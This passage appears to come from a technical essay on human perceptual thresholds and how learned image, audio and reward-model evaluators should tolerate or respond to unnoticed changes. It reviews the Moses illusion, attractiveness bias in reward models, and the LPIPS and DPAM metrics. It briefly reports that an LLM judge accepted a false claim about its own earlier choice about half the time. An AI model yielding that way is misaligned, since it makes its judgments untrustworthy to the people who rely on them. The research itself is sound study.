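At the average viewer's threshold, half the audience can see the damage. The keenest observer's threshold is more cautious, but it keeps falling as the engineer tests more people. Choosing the level of damage that a fixed percentage of viewers would miss avoids this problem, although the level for 99% is hard to estimate from the 30 people per image in the main dataset that Lin and colleagues used. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of viewers' thresholds. Lin and colleagues compared many distributions because thresholds don't always follow a bell curve. In one earlier dataset, only 29 of 50 images passed a test for normality.

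Some methods hide the choice of whose threshold to use. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* describes a procedure that gives each comparison to a randomly selected person and treats the crowd as a single observer. This is efficient, but it yields one threshold for the population and does not show how many people can see damage well below that threshold.

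Lin and colleagues note that the required share may vary with the application. It seems reasonable to set it by how much harm a missed change would do, and to whom. Little harm is done if a quarter of viewers see slight blur in a free video. In a contract, the proofreader's threshold for errors is a better guide than the average reader's. An evaluator that trains another system should also lean towards the thresholds of more sensitive observers, since training can accumulate many small changes that the average person would miss.

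### The Moses illusion

Even keen observers can overlook something that matters to them. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, trace research on this "Moses illusion" to a 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable and included four with a wrong name or detail. Participants answered these as if the wording were correct 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge. The error rate fell to 26.5% in a second experiment, in which participants judged statements true or false and the wrong term came at the start of the sentence. In a third experiment, more participants missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and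 replacing Moses with Nixon removed the illusion.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss false details because they don't try hard enough. In four experiments, 914 participants each answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false detail. The options always included "don't know" and one for questions that had no valid answer. In the first two experiments, participants gave the expected but wrong answer to 49% and 53% of the questions with a false detail. In the second experiment, the rate was still 52% among questions whose key fact the participant could supply afterwards.

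The last two experiments added money. Depending on their group, students gained or lost nothing, 15 cents or 30 cents per answer, and those in the top group could earn up to 12 euros on top of their fee. Across both experiments, the error rate was 45% with no money at stake and 39% with 30 cents at stake. The effect was statistically significant only in the first of the two and in the pooled data. With more money at stake, students skipped more questions but did not give more correct answers. The researchers calculated that they had paid about 4 euros per participant to prevent one error.

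About half of readers can therefore miss a single wrong name that makes a question nonsense. An evaluator that also missed such errors could give full marks to a Bible lesson that puts Moses on the Ark. People who missed the error would presumably still want it corrected once someone pointed it out, so missing a change does not show that they are indifferent to it.

One possible response is that these people *can* tell Moses from Noah, since nearly everyone would find the difference if asked to compare the two versions of the question side by side. On this view, they only failed to notice the change, so the argument never applied to it. That seems right, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether the observer has an original to compare with. Image tests usually provide one, while someone reading a chatbot's reply has only the reply. A human invariance profile based on pairs would therefore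 list the wrong name as obvious, and one based on single replies would list it as often missed, but neither would measure how serious the error is.

The defender could instead define value by what people would want if they had inspected carefully and knew the facts. The premise is then that two things do not differ in value for people who cannot tell them apart even under those conditions. This is much more plausible, but thresholds from quick judgments no longer support it. The experiments with money also suggest that motivating people to try harder does not make them careful enough.

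A one-character bug in code is a further problem for the view that changes people miss should be ignored. Suppose a website admits users if `age >= 18`, and an edit deletes the equals sign. A reviewer could easily skim past `age > 18`, but the site now turns away every eighteen-year-old. The defender may reply that the people turned away notice the change, but then "cannot tell apart" has to cover an output's consequences as well as its appearance, and a threshold experiment does not measure consequences. Some harms also never become noticeable. If a chatbot's advice about a drug slightly raises the risk of a stroke, no patient who has one can tell whether the advice caused it.

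### Influence without noticing

A change can also affect people's choices without their knowing it. An adversarial perturbation is a slight adjustment to an image's pixels that makes a neural network misclassify the image, for example by labeling an elephant as a clock. People still see an elephant, and if they notice the perturbation at all, they take it for meaningless noise.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that these perturbations also bias human choices. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photo, each altered to push neural networks towards a different wrong class, such as cat or truck. With no time limit, they chose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. The largest change to any pixel was between 2 and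 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

Participants tended to choose the version that the perturbation favoured. With changes of 2 levels, they did so on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images. Participants gave different answers about the same pair when asked different questions, so they can't simply have been picking the sharper or noisier picture.

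An effect of two percentage points is tiny but was reliable, and it would shift about 20,000 of a million choices. A change this small would count as undetectable in a test that sets the threshold at 75% correct. However, Veerabadran and colleagues did not show that the perturbations were invisible. In a control for a related experiment, the altered images looked more distorted than the comparison images. The results are therefore evidence of an influence that people would struggle to explain, whether or not they could see its cause.

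However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with neural networks on earlier adversarial images, and that this agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With better controls, the agreement dropped to near chance. The paired design of Veerabadran and colleagues is less open to this objection because both pictures come from the same photo.

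Whether an unnoticed change to an image matters depends on how it affects viewers' judgments. Making an omelette look slightly more like a cat harms nobody. Veerabadran and colleagues raise, but did not test, the more worrying possibility that a change could make someone's photo look more trustworthy. An evaluator that screens images for manipulation should respond to that kind of change even if viewers don't notice it.

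People can show a preference even among identical items. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. An evaluator trained on those choices could learn to favour the right-hand item, although the people would probably reject that rule.

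Wu's experiment shows that people can also miss a change to something they have just judged. Fifty annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the better one. On four trials each, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the swapped reply as specific and accurate, even though it called Lucifer a planet.

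The failure of some of Wu's participants to object is poor evidence that they found the two replies equally good. The page showed only one reply, and some people who raised no objection wrote justifications that fitted their original choice. Many pairs may well have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. But a weak preference does not make the difference between two replies unimportant, because a reply that calls Lucifer a planet is false even if its readers accept it.

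### Responding to what should not count

People's responses can mislead an evaluator, just as their oversights can. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 participants rank 20 sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", then rate how attractive they found each face. The participants believed AI had generated every face, but half were real photographs.

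To limit differences in image quality, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetics instruction (p = 0.0006). The bias was stronger under the aesthetics instruction (p = 0.028). But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

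Such a bias could affect leaderboards that rank image generators by people's votes. The researchers used the participants' choices to simulate Elo ratings, a chess rating system similar to the Bradley-Terry model. When they selected attractive AI faces and less attractive real ones (average ratings of 68 and 34), the AI faces led by 124 points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points, or about 52%. These selected match-ups show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, but they don't measure how distorted any existing one is.

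Mannering and colleagues then tested five reward models trained on human preferences. They used an image-editing model to vary 40 attributes of 100 faces, one attribute at a time, and measured how strongly each edit correlated with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It came fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose annotation instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Attractiveness was not in the top five for either of two comparison models trained without human preference data. The edits may have altered other features too, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness labels on unedited photographs (0.35 in each of two datasets).

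The bias grows when a system optimizes for the score. The researchers asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to steer the result. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The score also rose, even though the pictures now contradicted the request.

For participants who ranked pictures by aesthetic preference, an evaluator should arguably respect the influence of beauty, since it is part of what people value in a picture. The other participants had to judge image quality, which doesn't depend on a person's looks. Their bias was an error by the standard of their own task, so we can reject it without first settling what people ought to find beautiful. Raters of text may also respond to length, jargon or flattery, and decoys and anchors can shift choices even when the judged item stays the same.

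To correct the reward models, Mannering and colleagues first wrote down a norm: a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt explicitly asks for it. They then replaced each score S with

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁,

where A is the face's predicted attractiveness. They chose β₀ and β₁ to keep Ŝ close to S while making it carry as little information about A as possible. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The adjustment weakens the dependence across many images but does not guarantee the same score when one face changes. It also inherits any bias in the model that predicts attractiveness.

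### Four cases

Whether people notice a change and whether it ought to count are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | Relevant change | Nuisance change |
|---|---|---|
| People notice it | A wrong departure time, when readers are checking the times. The evaluator should respond at least as readily as they do. | A more attractive face, when the task is to judge image quality. The evaluator should ignore it, although people respond. |
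| People miss it | Moses in place of Noah, or `>` in place of `>=`. The evaluator should respond, although people do not. | Light compression of a holiday photo. The evaluator should tolerate it up to the human threshold. |

A threshold shows whether people notice a change, but not whether the change is relevant. Once a developer knows which changes are relevant, thresholds can set a minimum sensitivity for relevant changes that people notice and a margin for nuisance changes that they miss. In the other two cases, an evaluator that copied people would be wrong, because it would miss relevant changes that people miss and respond to nuisance changes that they notice.

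Ground truth, where it exists, is usually the best way to decide whether a change should count. A developer can check the ferry's departure time against a timetable, and can expose the website's bug with a test that enters an age of 18. Neither check depends on what a reader notices, although tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. When people respond to something that should not count, the developer needs an explicit norm, like the one for attractive faces. Writing the norm down also lets others dispute it.

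Many changes, such as a clearer explanation or a ruder tone, have no ground truth, so the developer needs careful or expert judgment. The Moses experiments suggest that redesigning the task increases care more than paying people extra. Monetary incentives lowered the error rate by about six percentage points, while the 1981 study roughly halved it by using true-or-false statements that opened with the wrong term. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite evidence that expertise reduces the illusion.

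A developer cannot assume that an LLM judge will be this careful. Wu had fifteen LLM judges choose between two replies, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost never accepted the false claim, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time when it had given only its choice. That rate was 1.5% when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation.

Whether an evaluator should ignore a change can also depend on the evaluator's purpose. Light compression is harmless in a holiday photo, but it may erase the evidence an investigator needs to tell whether someone has doctored the picture, even though the photo looks exactly the same.

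## Building measured human thresholds into an evaluator

Once developers have decided which changes are nuisances and measured when people notice them, they need to make the evaluator tolerate those changes. They can redesign the network so that the changes affect its output less, as researchers did for images in 2022. They can also train the network on people's answers from a threshold experiment, as researchers did for speech in 2020. More accurate metrics have appeared since, but these two are still good examples of how to build human thresholds into an evaluator.

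### How far an image can move unnoticed

Most image metrics compare a picture with its reference position by position, so a slight misalignment can produce a large distance. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) set out to make LPIPS tolerate misalignments too small for people to see, and they measured the largest shift that people miss. They cut two patches, each 256 pixels square, from each of 50 photographs, with the second shifted by 0 to 9 pixels. Participants saw the two patches side by side and judged whether they were the same. The researchers excluded two of the 32 participants for failures such as calling more than two-thirds of the unshifted pairs different. The other 30 gave 1,500 answers, 150 for each size of shift.

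Participants judged the patches to be the same in 80.7% of trials with a 1-pixel shift, 56.0% with 2 pixels, 34.7% with 3 and 10.0% with 9. They also called identical patches different in 6.7% of trials. If we assume they said "different" at that same rate whenever they missed a shift, they detected 14% of 1-pixel shifts, 40% of 2-pixel shifts and 63% of 3-pixel shifts. They would then detect a shift of about two and a half pixels, or 1% of the width of the patch, half the time.

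The researchers told participants that the images might be shifted. In a pilot study, people had been confused when asked only whether two images looked the same, and many thought they should compare the objects in the pictures or look for flaws. The warning made the question clear, but it probably also made participants more sensitive to shifts than ordinary viewers. A developer who uses their threshold to decide which shifts to tolerate would therefore err on the side of caution. The side-by-side layout has the opposite effect, because a flicker test would probably reveal even a 1-pixel shift as a jump.

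### Counting rank flips

To test metrics, Ghildyal and Liu used the dataset behind LPIPS, in which each item consists of a reference and two distorted copies. They moved both copies sideways by 1, 2 or 3 pixels, left the reference where it was, and checked whether the metric changed its choice of the closer copy. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two distances before the shift, and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ for the distances after it. The rank-flip rate is the share of items for which

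(s₁ < s₂) ≠ (ŝ₁ < ŝ₂).

If the distances go from 0.30 and 0.34 to 0.41 and 0.39, the item counts as a flip. If they go to 0.50 and 0.54, it does not, even though both have risen a lot. The flip rate therefore tests only ordering, and a metric can pass it even when its scores change by more than a set tolerance. *HAPS* (2026), a paper on similarity metrics for computer-generated images of stained tissue, measures the size of the change with a second index, defined as the change in the median score after a slight shift or rotation, as a fraction of the score's full range.

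As with any tolerance, a low rate is only worth having if the metric still agrees with people about which copy is closer.

### Anti-aliasing

The network inside LPIPS, usually AlexNet, slides small filters across the picture. When the picture moves, the feature maps move with it and no longer line up with those of the reference. The network also discards positions along the way. AlexNet's first layer computes its filters only at every fourth pixel, a spacing called the stride, so which details survive depends on where those pixels fall.

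Suppose a layer keeps every second value in a row of features. From 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, it keeps 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 and the layer keeps 8, 8, 8. This effect is called aliasing, and blurring the row before discarding values reduces it. If we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, both rows become 4, 4, 4, 4 (ignoring the ends), so it no longer matters which positions the layer keeps. BlurPool, a network layer originally designed for image classifiers, blurs features in this way before discarding any.

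The blur also erased the stripes, and a quality metric may need such fine detail. Ghildyal and Liu therefore combined BlurPool with a shorter stride in the first layer, so that more of the discarding happened after the blur. They also widened the padding around the image, because networks can pick up absolute position from the borders. In one series of tests, plain LPIPS flipped 2.87% of rankings after a 1-pixel shift. BlurPool with wider padding and a first-layer stride of 2 reduced this to 1.46%, and a stride of 1 reduced it to 0.66%. Moving the blur ahead of the activation function, the step that sets negative values to zero, lowered it to 0.57%.

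The table gives the main comparison, on images 256 pixels wide. The two right-hand columns come from networks trained on patches of that size with the original LPIPS training settings, so the networks differ only in design.

| Shift | Judged "same" by people | Flips, LPIPS as released | Flips, LPIPS retrained | Flips, redesigned LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 80.7% | 2.81% | 2.58% | 0.66% |
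| 2 pixels | 56.0% | 3.41% | 3.59% | 1.24% |
| 3 pixels | 34.7% | 3.84% | 3.53% | 1.79% |

On the original, unshifted images, the redesigned metric agreed with 70.39% of human choices and the retrained one with 70.54%, so the extra tolerance barely reduced agreement. It may have made the metric worse in other ways, since Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* that shift-tolerant LPIPS is much worse than LPIPS at predicting how a background pattern hides a faint one.

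Most participants noticed a 3-pixel shift, but an evaluator still makes a mistake if shifting both copies by 3 pixels changes which one it ranks closer to the reference. Moving both by the same amount gives no reason to change the ranking, whether or not people can see the shift. The measured threshold matters for the distance between a picture and its own shifted copy, which should stay small as long as people see no difference.

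Ghildyal and Liu used their participants' answers to check that distance, not to train the metric. They ranked 301 shifted and unshifted pairs by the metric's distance and scored how well the ranking separated pairs that people called different from those they called the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score rose modestly, from 0.740 for retrained LPIPS to 0.771 for the redesigned version.

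Since 2022, many image systems have switched to vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them as a sequence. A small shift changes the contents of every patch, and these networks are more sensitive to shifts than older networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) redesigns a vision transformer to filter before each reduction in resolution and to use attention weights that stay the same when the whole image moves. In the smallest model, the share of images that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 83.7% to 99.2%, while accuracy stayed at about 70%. An earlier method, which picks its sampling positions to suit each image, reached 100% for whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% for half-pixel shifts.

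These models are classifiers, which take one picture at a time. A metric compares two pictures, only one of which is shifted, so a developer who uses one of these models in a metric would have to measure its tolerance again.

### Human sensitivity as a formula

Where psychophysicists have measured a whole curve, a developer can build it into the evaluator. The contrast sensitivity function, for example, describes how people detect stripes of medium width at lower contrast than very broad or very fine ones. Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2020), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, used this function to choose features from pretrained networks. They scored each feature channel by how strongly it responded to changes in stripe width where human sensitivity is high, and by how selective it was for the angle of the stripes. High-scoring channels predicted people's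 quality ratings better than low-scoring ones.

ColorVideoVDP, a metric for images and video, includes a contrast sensitivity model. Of the 34 metrics that Hammou and colleagues tested, it followed human detection of faint patterns most closely, with an alignment score of 0.89. This result is partly circular, because the same sensitivity model supplied the human thresholds for the test. Surprisingly, two variants with an added machine-learned component scored only 0.67 and 0.26. Later training can evidently undo a threshold that the designers built in, so they need to repeat the test on the finished metric.

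### Training an audio metric on thresholds

In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) used human thresholds as training data for a metric now known as DPAM. Online workers heard two speech recordings of about 2.5 seconds and said whether they were exactly the same or different. The second was a copy of the first with an added distortion, such as noise, echo, MP3 compression or several of these in sequence, at a strength ρ between 0 and 100.

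The researchers used an adaptive procedure to find each listener's threshold, since obvious answers teach the network little. They assumed that the listener says "different" with a probability c(ρ) that follows a cumulative bell curve with mean μ, the threshold, and spread σ. Writing h = 1 for "different" and h = 0 for "same", the likelihood of the answers so far is

L(μ, σ) = ∏ⱼ [hⱼ · c(ρⱼ) + (1 − hⱼ) · (1 − c(ρⱼ))].

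In each bracket, only the probability of the answer the listener gave remains. The program finds the μ and σ that maximize the product and plays the next pair at strength μ. If σ is 10 and a listener says "same" at strength 20 and "different" at 60, the best estimate of μ is the midpoint, 40. A "different" answer at 40 then lowers the estimate to about 30, which becomes the strength of the next pair. In the real test, prior assumptions about μ and σ stopped the first few answers from counting too heavily, and the program moved the strength up or down if a listener kept giving the same answer.

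Each task contained 30 comparisons. Six had obvious distortions, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got one of those wrong. They kept 1,812 of 2,000 completed tasks, or about 55,000 judgments. These were split almost evenly between "same" and "different", as they should be near a threshold.

Listeners answered "same" below their final estimated threshold and "different" above it 88.3% of the time. This figure is inflated because the program fitted each threshold to the same answers, about ten per threshold. Someone who answered at random on ten strengths fixed in advance would still agree with the best-fitting threshold about 71% of the time. The figure suggests that most listeners were not guessing, but a fairer test would have checked the thresholds against answers that the program had not used.

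### The distance and the loss

DPAM measures distance much as LPIPS does. A network with 14 layers processes both recordings, x and y, and the distance is

D(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / (Tₗ Cₗ)) · ‖wₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(y))‖₁.

Fₗ(x) stands for the activations at layer l, which has Tₗ time steps and Cₗ channels. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight in wₗ, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The researchers kept the weights non-negative so that a bigger difference in a feature can never reduce the measured distance between two recordings.

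A small second network turns D into a predicted probability ĥ that the listener says "different". Training minimizes the cross-entropy

−h log ĥ − (1 − h) log(1 − ĥ).

If the network predicts ĥ = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the listener says "different" and 2.30 when the listener says "same". For a kind of pair that listeners call different 30% of the time, the average loss is smallest at ĥ = 0.3. Training therefore fits a psychometric function instead of forcing all undetected differences to zero, so many small steps can add up to a large distance.

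### Mixed results above the threshold

The researchers tested DPAM on recordings from other studies, in which listeners had heard a reference and two altered versions and chosen the version that sounded closer to the reference. They compared it with PESQ, an older, hand-designed measure of telephone speech quality. In one set of recordings, a program had tried to restore missing high frequencies. The differences there are subtle, and DPAM matched 87.7% of listeners' choices, while PESQ matched 38.1%, which is worse than guessing. PESQ did better on synthetic speech from several generators, matching 88.6% of choices compared with 70% for DPAM.

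| Recordings | DPAM, 2020 paper | PESQ, 2020 paper | DPAM, 2021 paper | PESQ, 2021 paper | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored high frequencies | 87.7% | 38.1% | 87.7% | 38.1% | 75.9% |
| Synthetic speech | 70.0% | 88.6% | 61.5% | 67.1% | 88.5% |
| Simulated distortions | 71.8% | 86.1% | 71.8% | 86.1% | 87.7% |

DPAM also scored lower than PESQ on simulated distortions, which were of the same kinds as in DPAM's training data, so unfamiliar distortions can't be the whole explanation. For another version of the metric, the researchers took a network trained to classify everyday sounds and tuned it on the threshold data. Tuning raised its score on restored high frequencies from 70.5% to 86%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 77.3% to 73.5% and on simulated distortions from 83.9% to 80.3%. Threshold answers show when a difference becomes audible but contain little information about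 which of two plainly audible distortions is worse.

In *CDPAM*, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) responded by adding about 30,000 judgments of larger differences, in which listeners chose which of two recordings was closer to a third. They also pretrained the network on about 100,000 examples without human labels. CDPAM did much better than DPAM on synthetic speech but worse on the subtle high-frequency differences. PESQ beats DPAM on synthetic speech in both papers, but the papers report different figures for the two metrics, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

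*JPEG AIC2026* similarly reports that thresholds from a group of viewers do not reliably estimate image quality above or below the threshold, and that newer datasets place images on a scale marked in fractions of a just-noticeable difference (JND). Its own collection has 9,618 compressed images, ranging from 0.2 to 4 JND in steps of about 0.2. So far the spacing comes from the metric ColorVideoVDP rather than from viewers, so the collection can't yet serve as an independent check on that metric. The 36 metrics compared in the paper, including shift-tolerant LPIPS, disagreed more as the steps got smaller.

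Thresholds for speech don't carry over easily to other sounds either. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared existing metrics, including CDPAM, with listeners' ratings of subtly altered music. The best correlation was 0.35, and the researchers trained a new metric on judgments of music.

DPAM worked well as a training target. Manocha and colleagues trained a program to remove background noise from speech by minimizing DPAM distances. They compared it with a program of the same size trained with features from sound classification instead, and with three other noise removers. For each of 600 recordings, 15 workers chose between two cleaned versions. By majority vote, they preferred the DPAM-trained program to all four others at every noise level. Its lead over the program of the same size was largest on the least noisy recordings,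 where the remaining flaws are subtle and threshold data should help most. Optimizing against a metric often exposes its weaknesses, so listeners' preference for the result is stronger evidence for DPAM than a correlation with their judgments on fixed recordings.

### Measured and stipulated invariances

DPAM also learned to tolerate short delays. During training, the researchers randomly added a quarter of a second of silence to the beginning or end of the audio so that the network would learn to ignore it. They did this without testing whether listeners would notice the silence, which is a tenth of the length of a clip. Someone asked whether two recordings are *exactly* the same might well call a delayed copy different.

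We can call an invariance or tolerance measured if someone has tested how people respond to the change under stated conditions, and stipulated if the designers chose it. The training method does not show which kind it is, since a developer can implement either with added silence or a blurring layer.

Stipulating an invariance is often reasonable. For example, when a recording starts doesn't affect how good the speech sounds. CDPAM kept the added silence and also lowered the volume of training recordings at random by up to 20 decibels, so that its scores wouldn't depend on loudness. A drop of 20 decibels cuts the amplitude to a tenth, which is easy to hear, so this choice can't be justified by human thresholds. It treats volume as separate from speech quality, which makes sense for judging a noise remover but not for checking that podcast episodes are equally loud.

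Errors in the two kinds of invariance also need different fixes. Developers can repeat the measurement if a threshold is wrong because the experiment was poor or viewing conditions have changed. But when a stipulated invariance is wrong because the change matters after all, a bigger listening test for detecting the change won't help, since the mistake was about what the metric is for. Penalizing a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently carries the same risk, because someone has to decide which rewrites count as paraphrases.

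Some stipulations are guesses about perception, which an experiment can check. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues assumed that shifting an image by a few pixels hardly affects human judgments. They trained their metric, PIM, without human answers, using pairs of video frames a thirtieth of a second apart and keeping the information that both frames share. In Ghildyal and Liu's tests, one version of PIM flipped only 0.79% of rankings after a 1-pixel shift, almost as few as the redesigned LPIPS, but it agreed with fewer human choices (67.45%). Their user study supports the assumption for a 1-pixel shift, but by 3 pixels most people said the images were different.

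Other systems borrow thresholds from earlier experiments. For *JSQA*, Fan and Williamson (2025) pretrained a speech-quality model on pairs of recordings with the same sentence and background noise, at noise levels up to 6 decibels apart. They trained the model to represent recordings within a pair similarly and recordings from different pairs differently. To check that listeners would not hear the difference within a pair, they used a classifier trained on earlier listening data. It put 96.73% of the pairs below the threshold. They acknowledge that thresholds vary with the noise, the room and the listener's attention.

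After further training on people's quality ratings, the model's predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.821, compared with 0.712 for the same network without the pretraining. But the experiment did not include a model pretrained on clearly audible differences, so the gain may come from pretraining in general rather than from the threshold. Pulling undetectable pairs together could also pull a clean recording toward a very noisy one, because a series of steps too small to hear connects them. The later training on ratings presumably limits this effect, since it requires the model to score the two recordings differently.

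The most accurate recent image metrics do not need human thresholds. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) started from a vision transformer trained without human judgments of similarity. They kept only the 64 of 384 directions in its early features that most affect its final output. They used human ratings only to choose settings. The metric's average correlation with human ratings across four databases was 0.926, compared with 0.802 for a version of LPIPS.

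For very small changes, the main part of this metric is insensitive to at least 89% of the independent ways in which an image's pixels can vary. These invariances come from a network trained for other purposes, and nobody chose them or measured whether people share them. The metric also compares aligned images patch by patch, so a developer who needs tolerance to small shifts would have to test for it separately.

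## Comparing an evaluator's thresholds with human thresholds

Testing a finished metric against a human threshold takes an extra step, because a metric with a continuous score has no threshold of its own. If we rotate a photograph by a tenth of a degree, people who compare it with the original will see no difference, but the metric will return a small distance. It will return a larger distance for half a degree. Since any change gives a distance above zero, the score alone doesn't show where the change becomes noticeable.

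People have thresholds because their perception of the same picture varies from one look to the next. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) builds this variation into a model by treating each image as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution in an internal perceptual space. In one dimension, suppose the averages for two images are Δμ apart and each draw has a standard deviation of σ. An observer who has to pick the higher image, and goes by the draws, is right with probability

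P(correct) = Φ(Δμ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This reaches 75% when Δμ is about 0.95σ, so the model has a threshold. LPIPS and most other metrics have no σ, so researchers have to bring in a cut-off from outside.

### From a distance to an angle

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, took the cut-off from human observers. The affine transformations they studied were rotation, translation (shifting the picture), scaling and a change in the colour of the light. People see such changes whenever they move or the light changes, while the structure of the scene stays the same.

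The researchers tested six metrics. RMSE measures the typical difference between matching pixels, and SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The other four, LPIPS, PIM, DISTS and PerceptNet, use neural networks. DISTS is more tolerant of differences in texture, and PerceptNet's layers imitate early stages of human vision.

For each metric they first computed a response curve. They applied a transformation T of strength θ to S = 250 images from a collection and averaged the distances from the originals:

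d(θ) = (1/S) Σₛ d(iₛ, T_θ(iₛ)).

These curves are in different units, so a distance of 0.02 may be large for one metric and tiny for another. To put them on a common scale, the researchers used TID2013, a database of 25 pictures damaged in 24 ways at five strengths, with human ratings of the results. They rescaled the ratings so that 0 stood for invisible damage and 1 for the worst damage in the database. They then fitted, for each metric, the curve

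D = a · dᵇ

that best turned its distances into ratings.

The cut-off on this scale came from a 2AFC experiment. Five observers saw a damaged TID2013 picture together with its original and had to pick the damaged one. Each observer judged 20 levels of damage 15 times, for a total of 1,500 choices. The fitted psychometric function reached 75% correct at D = 0.44 ± 0.05.

The last step is to convert the cut-off of 0.44 back into a distance, (0.44/a)^(1/b), and use the response curve to find the angle, shift or enlargement that produces that distance. Suppose a hypothetical metric has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and its distance grows by 0.02 per degree of rotation. The cut-off distance is 0.22², or 0.048, which corresponds to 2.4 degrees. Replacing 0.44 with 0.39 and 0.49 gives a range of 1.9 to 3.0 degrees.

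### The metrics react to rotations that people miss

The researchers also measured human thresholds in 2AFC tasks with ImageNet photographs. The thresholds were 3.6 ± 1.5 degrees for rotation, 0.23 ± 0.10 degrees of visual angle for translation and a factor of 1.03 ± 0.02 for enlargement. Earlier experiments with artificial patterns had found similar thresholds for rotation and scale, but lower translation thresholds of 0.024 degrees in one study and 0.12 degrees in another. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the 0.024-degree threshold to a task that allowed unusually fine judgments of position.

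A metric passes for a given transformation if the human threshold lies within the metric's range. These are the results for ImageNet, where the metrics and the people judged the same kind of picture:

| | Rotation (degrees) | Translation (degrees of visual angle) | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.02 |
| RMSE | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 0.036 ± 0.010 | 1.008 ± 0.001 |
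| SSIM | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.033 ± 0.004 | 1.007 ± 0.001 |
| LPIPS | 0.15 ± 0.11 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 1.009 ± 0.001 |
| DISTS | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 1.008 ± 0.0001 |
| PerceptNet | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.036 ± 0.010 | 1.008 ± 0.001 |
| PIM | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 0.15 ± 0.13 | 1.009 ± 0.005 |

The human threshold for rotation is 16 to 33 times as large as the metrics' thresholds, so all six metrics respond to rotations that people miss. For translation, DISTS and PIM pass only because their ranges are so wide. A metric with the same central value as DISTS and a narrower range would fail, even though it would be more precise.

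The threshold for a change in the colour of the light depends on the direction of the change, so the researchers drew it as an ellipse around white. People tolerated larger shifts along the yellow–blue direction than along the red–green one. PIM's ellipse was closest to the human one on large pictures, and DISTS's was closest on small ones. PerceptNet's ellipse had a quite different orientation.

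The results also depended on the pictures. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, four of the six metrics passed for rotation. However, the human thresholds used for comparison were for photographs, and people may start to notice rotation at a different angle when looking at digits.

Picture size seems to explain much of the variation in rotation thresholds. RMSE's threshold was 1.1 degrees on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, and 0.10 degrees on the original pictures from TID2013, which are 512 by 384 pixels. Those rotations move the corners of the picture by about 0.4 and 0.6 pixels, so RMSE reached its cut-off at roughly the same pixel displacement in both.

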